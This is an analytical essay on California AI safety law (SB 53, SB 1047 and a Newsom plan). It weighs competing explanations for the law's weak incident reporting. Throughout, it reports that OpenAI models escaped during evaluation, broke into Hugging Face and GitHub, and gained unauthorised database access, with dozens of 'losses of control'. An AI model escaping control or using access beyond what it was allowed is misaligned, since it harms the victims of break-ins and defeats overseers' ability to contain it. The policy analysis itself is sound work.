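In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin supports the plan and would go further in places. He argues that full recursive self-improvement might become possible by summer 2027, so rules would need to be in place within three to nine months. A California law passed in 2027 would usually take effect the following January, too late for his timetable. But the Legislature can make a law take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each.

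Wiblin thought the biggest legal risk was a challenge in the courts. Opponents can also reuse the arguments they made against SB 53 in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz's concern about slower innovation and more powerful incumbents applies more strongly to a plan for compulsory testing and limits on research than it did to a disclosure law. President Trump has rejected calls for new AI regulation and described calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy".

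The plan also covers only catastrophic risk and leaves out discrimination, job losses and children's mental health. Its co-authors replied that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test for those harms later.

### Carnegie's assessment

Eight days before Newsom released the plan, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of how to put SB 53 into practice. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote that the law's "trust but verify" approach was meant to ease the evidence dilemma by producing information for future policy.

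They called the law a "critical first step" but said that California still had to strengthen independent testing, ensure the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. These are large gaps for a law meant to produce evidence. Under SB 53, the state must largely trust the information it receives because it has few ways to verify it.

They also noted that risks once considered hypothetical had now been documented, such as models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. The public learned about those break-ins from companies, not through SB 53. Their evidence therefore shows that better information was valuable, but not that the law had supplied it.

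Some contributors to the new study helped design this approach or have since joined organisations it affects. Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report that proposed it, now works for Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the study, now works for OpenAI. Another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services. The study lists these moves, unlike the 2024 paper by the seventeen academics, so readers can take them into account.

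### Competing explanations

Wiener and other supporters of a stronger law blame the demand for evidence. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 followed as a compromise. Two years after the veto, Newsom asked for recommendations on outside audits and a shutdown switch, both of which SB 1047 had included. Stein and Harris had predicted in Tech Policy Press (2025) that waiting for the governor's expert report would delay a meaningful AI liability law until at least 2026, and Bonta did have to sue under older laws.

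This explains why California had no compulsory audits when the attack happened. It doesn't fully explain why SB 53 is a weak source of evidence, because someone who wants more evidence has no reason to keep the internal-use summaries secret. Lobbying explains that better. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the law had become weaker after pressure from the technology industry.

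SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack either. It would have required a safety plan and a way to shut models down, but its ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk didn't apply to training and evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating its models when they escaped.

People who worry about premature rules can argue that SB 53 missed its target because legislators wrote it too early. The law defined incidents mainly by deaths and enormous financial losses, but the first alarming cases were break-ins that injured nobody. With another year's experience, legislators might have written a better definition.

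California chose a narrow definition of an incident even though legislators already had a better one. SB 1047 would have covered incidents in which a model demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm by acting on its own in a way no user had requested. The European code, published shortly before Newsom signed SB 53, covered serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone was hurt. The danger was also foreseeable. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

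The mistake has also been harder to correct than to recognise. Newsom ordered a review within about two months of OpenAI's announcement, but the old definition was still in force in early December.

Supporters of voluntary disclosure have a reasonable case too. OpenAI and Anthropic revealed embarrassing incidents that no law clearly required them to report, and OpenAI published much more detail than a brief SB 53 incident report would have. These disclosures were enough to change the governor's position. But OpenAI took ten weeks to reveal the GitHub incident, and it had told the public about only 27 losses of control when it had told the state about more than 80.

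A less flattering explanation is that disclosure worked because a victim noticed the break-in. Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI did, and the other disclosures followed within two weeks. After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI had little chance of keeping its part secret, and other developers had good reason to check their own records before somebody else did.

The timing fits this explanation well but doesn't prove it. OpenAI might have announced the attack anyway, and it had acted on the GitHub incident internally long before Hugging Face said anything. It also kept publishing incidents after the first wave of attention. A victim's complaint can explain why the disclosures began in July, but it doesn't tell us how many more there would have been if the law had required them.
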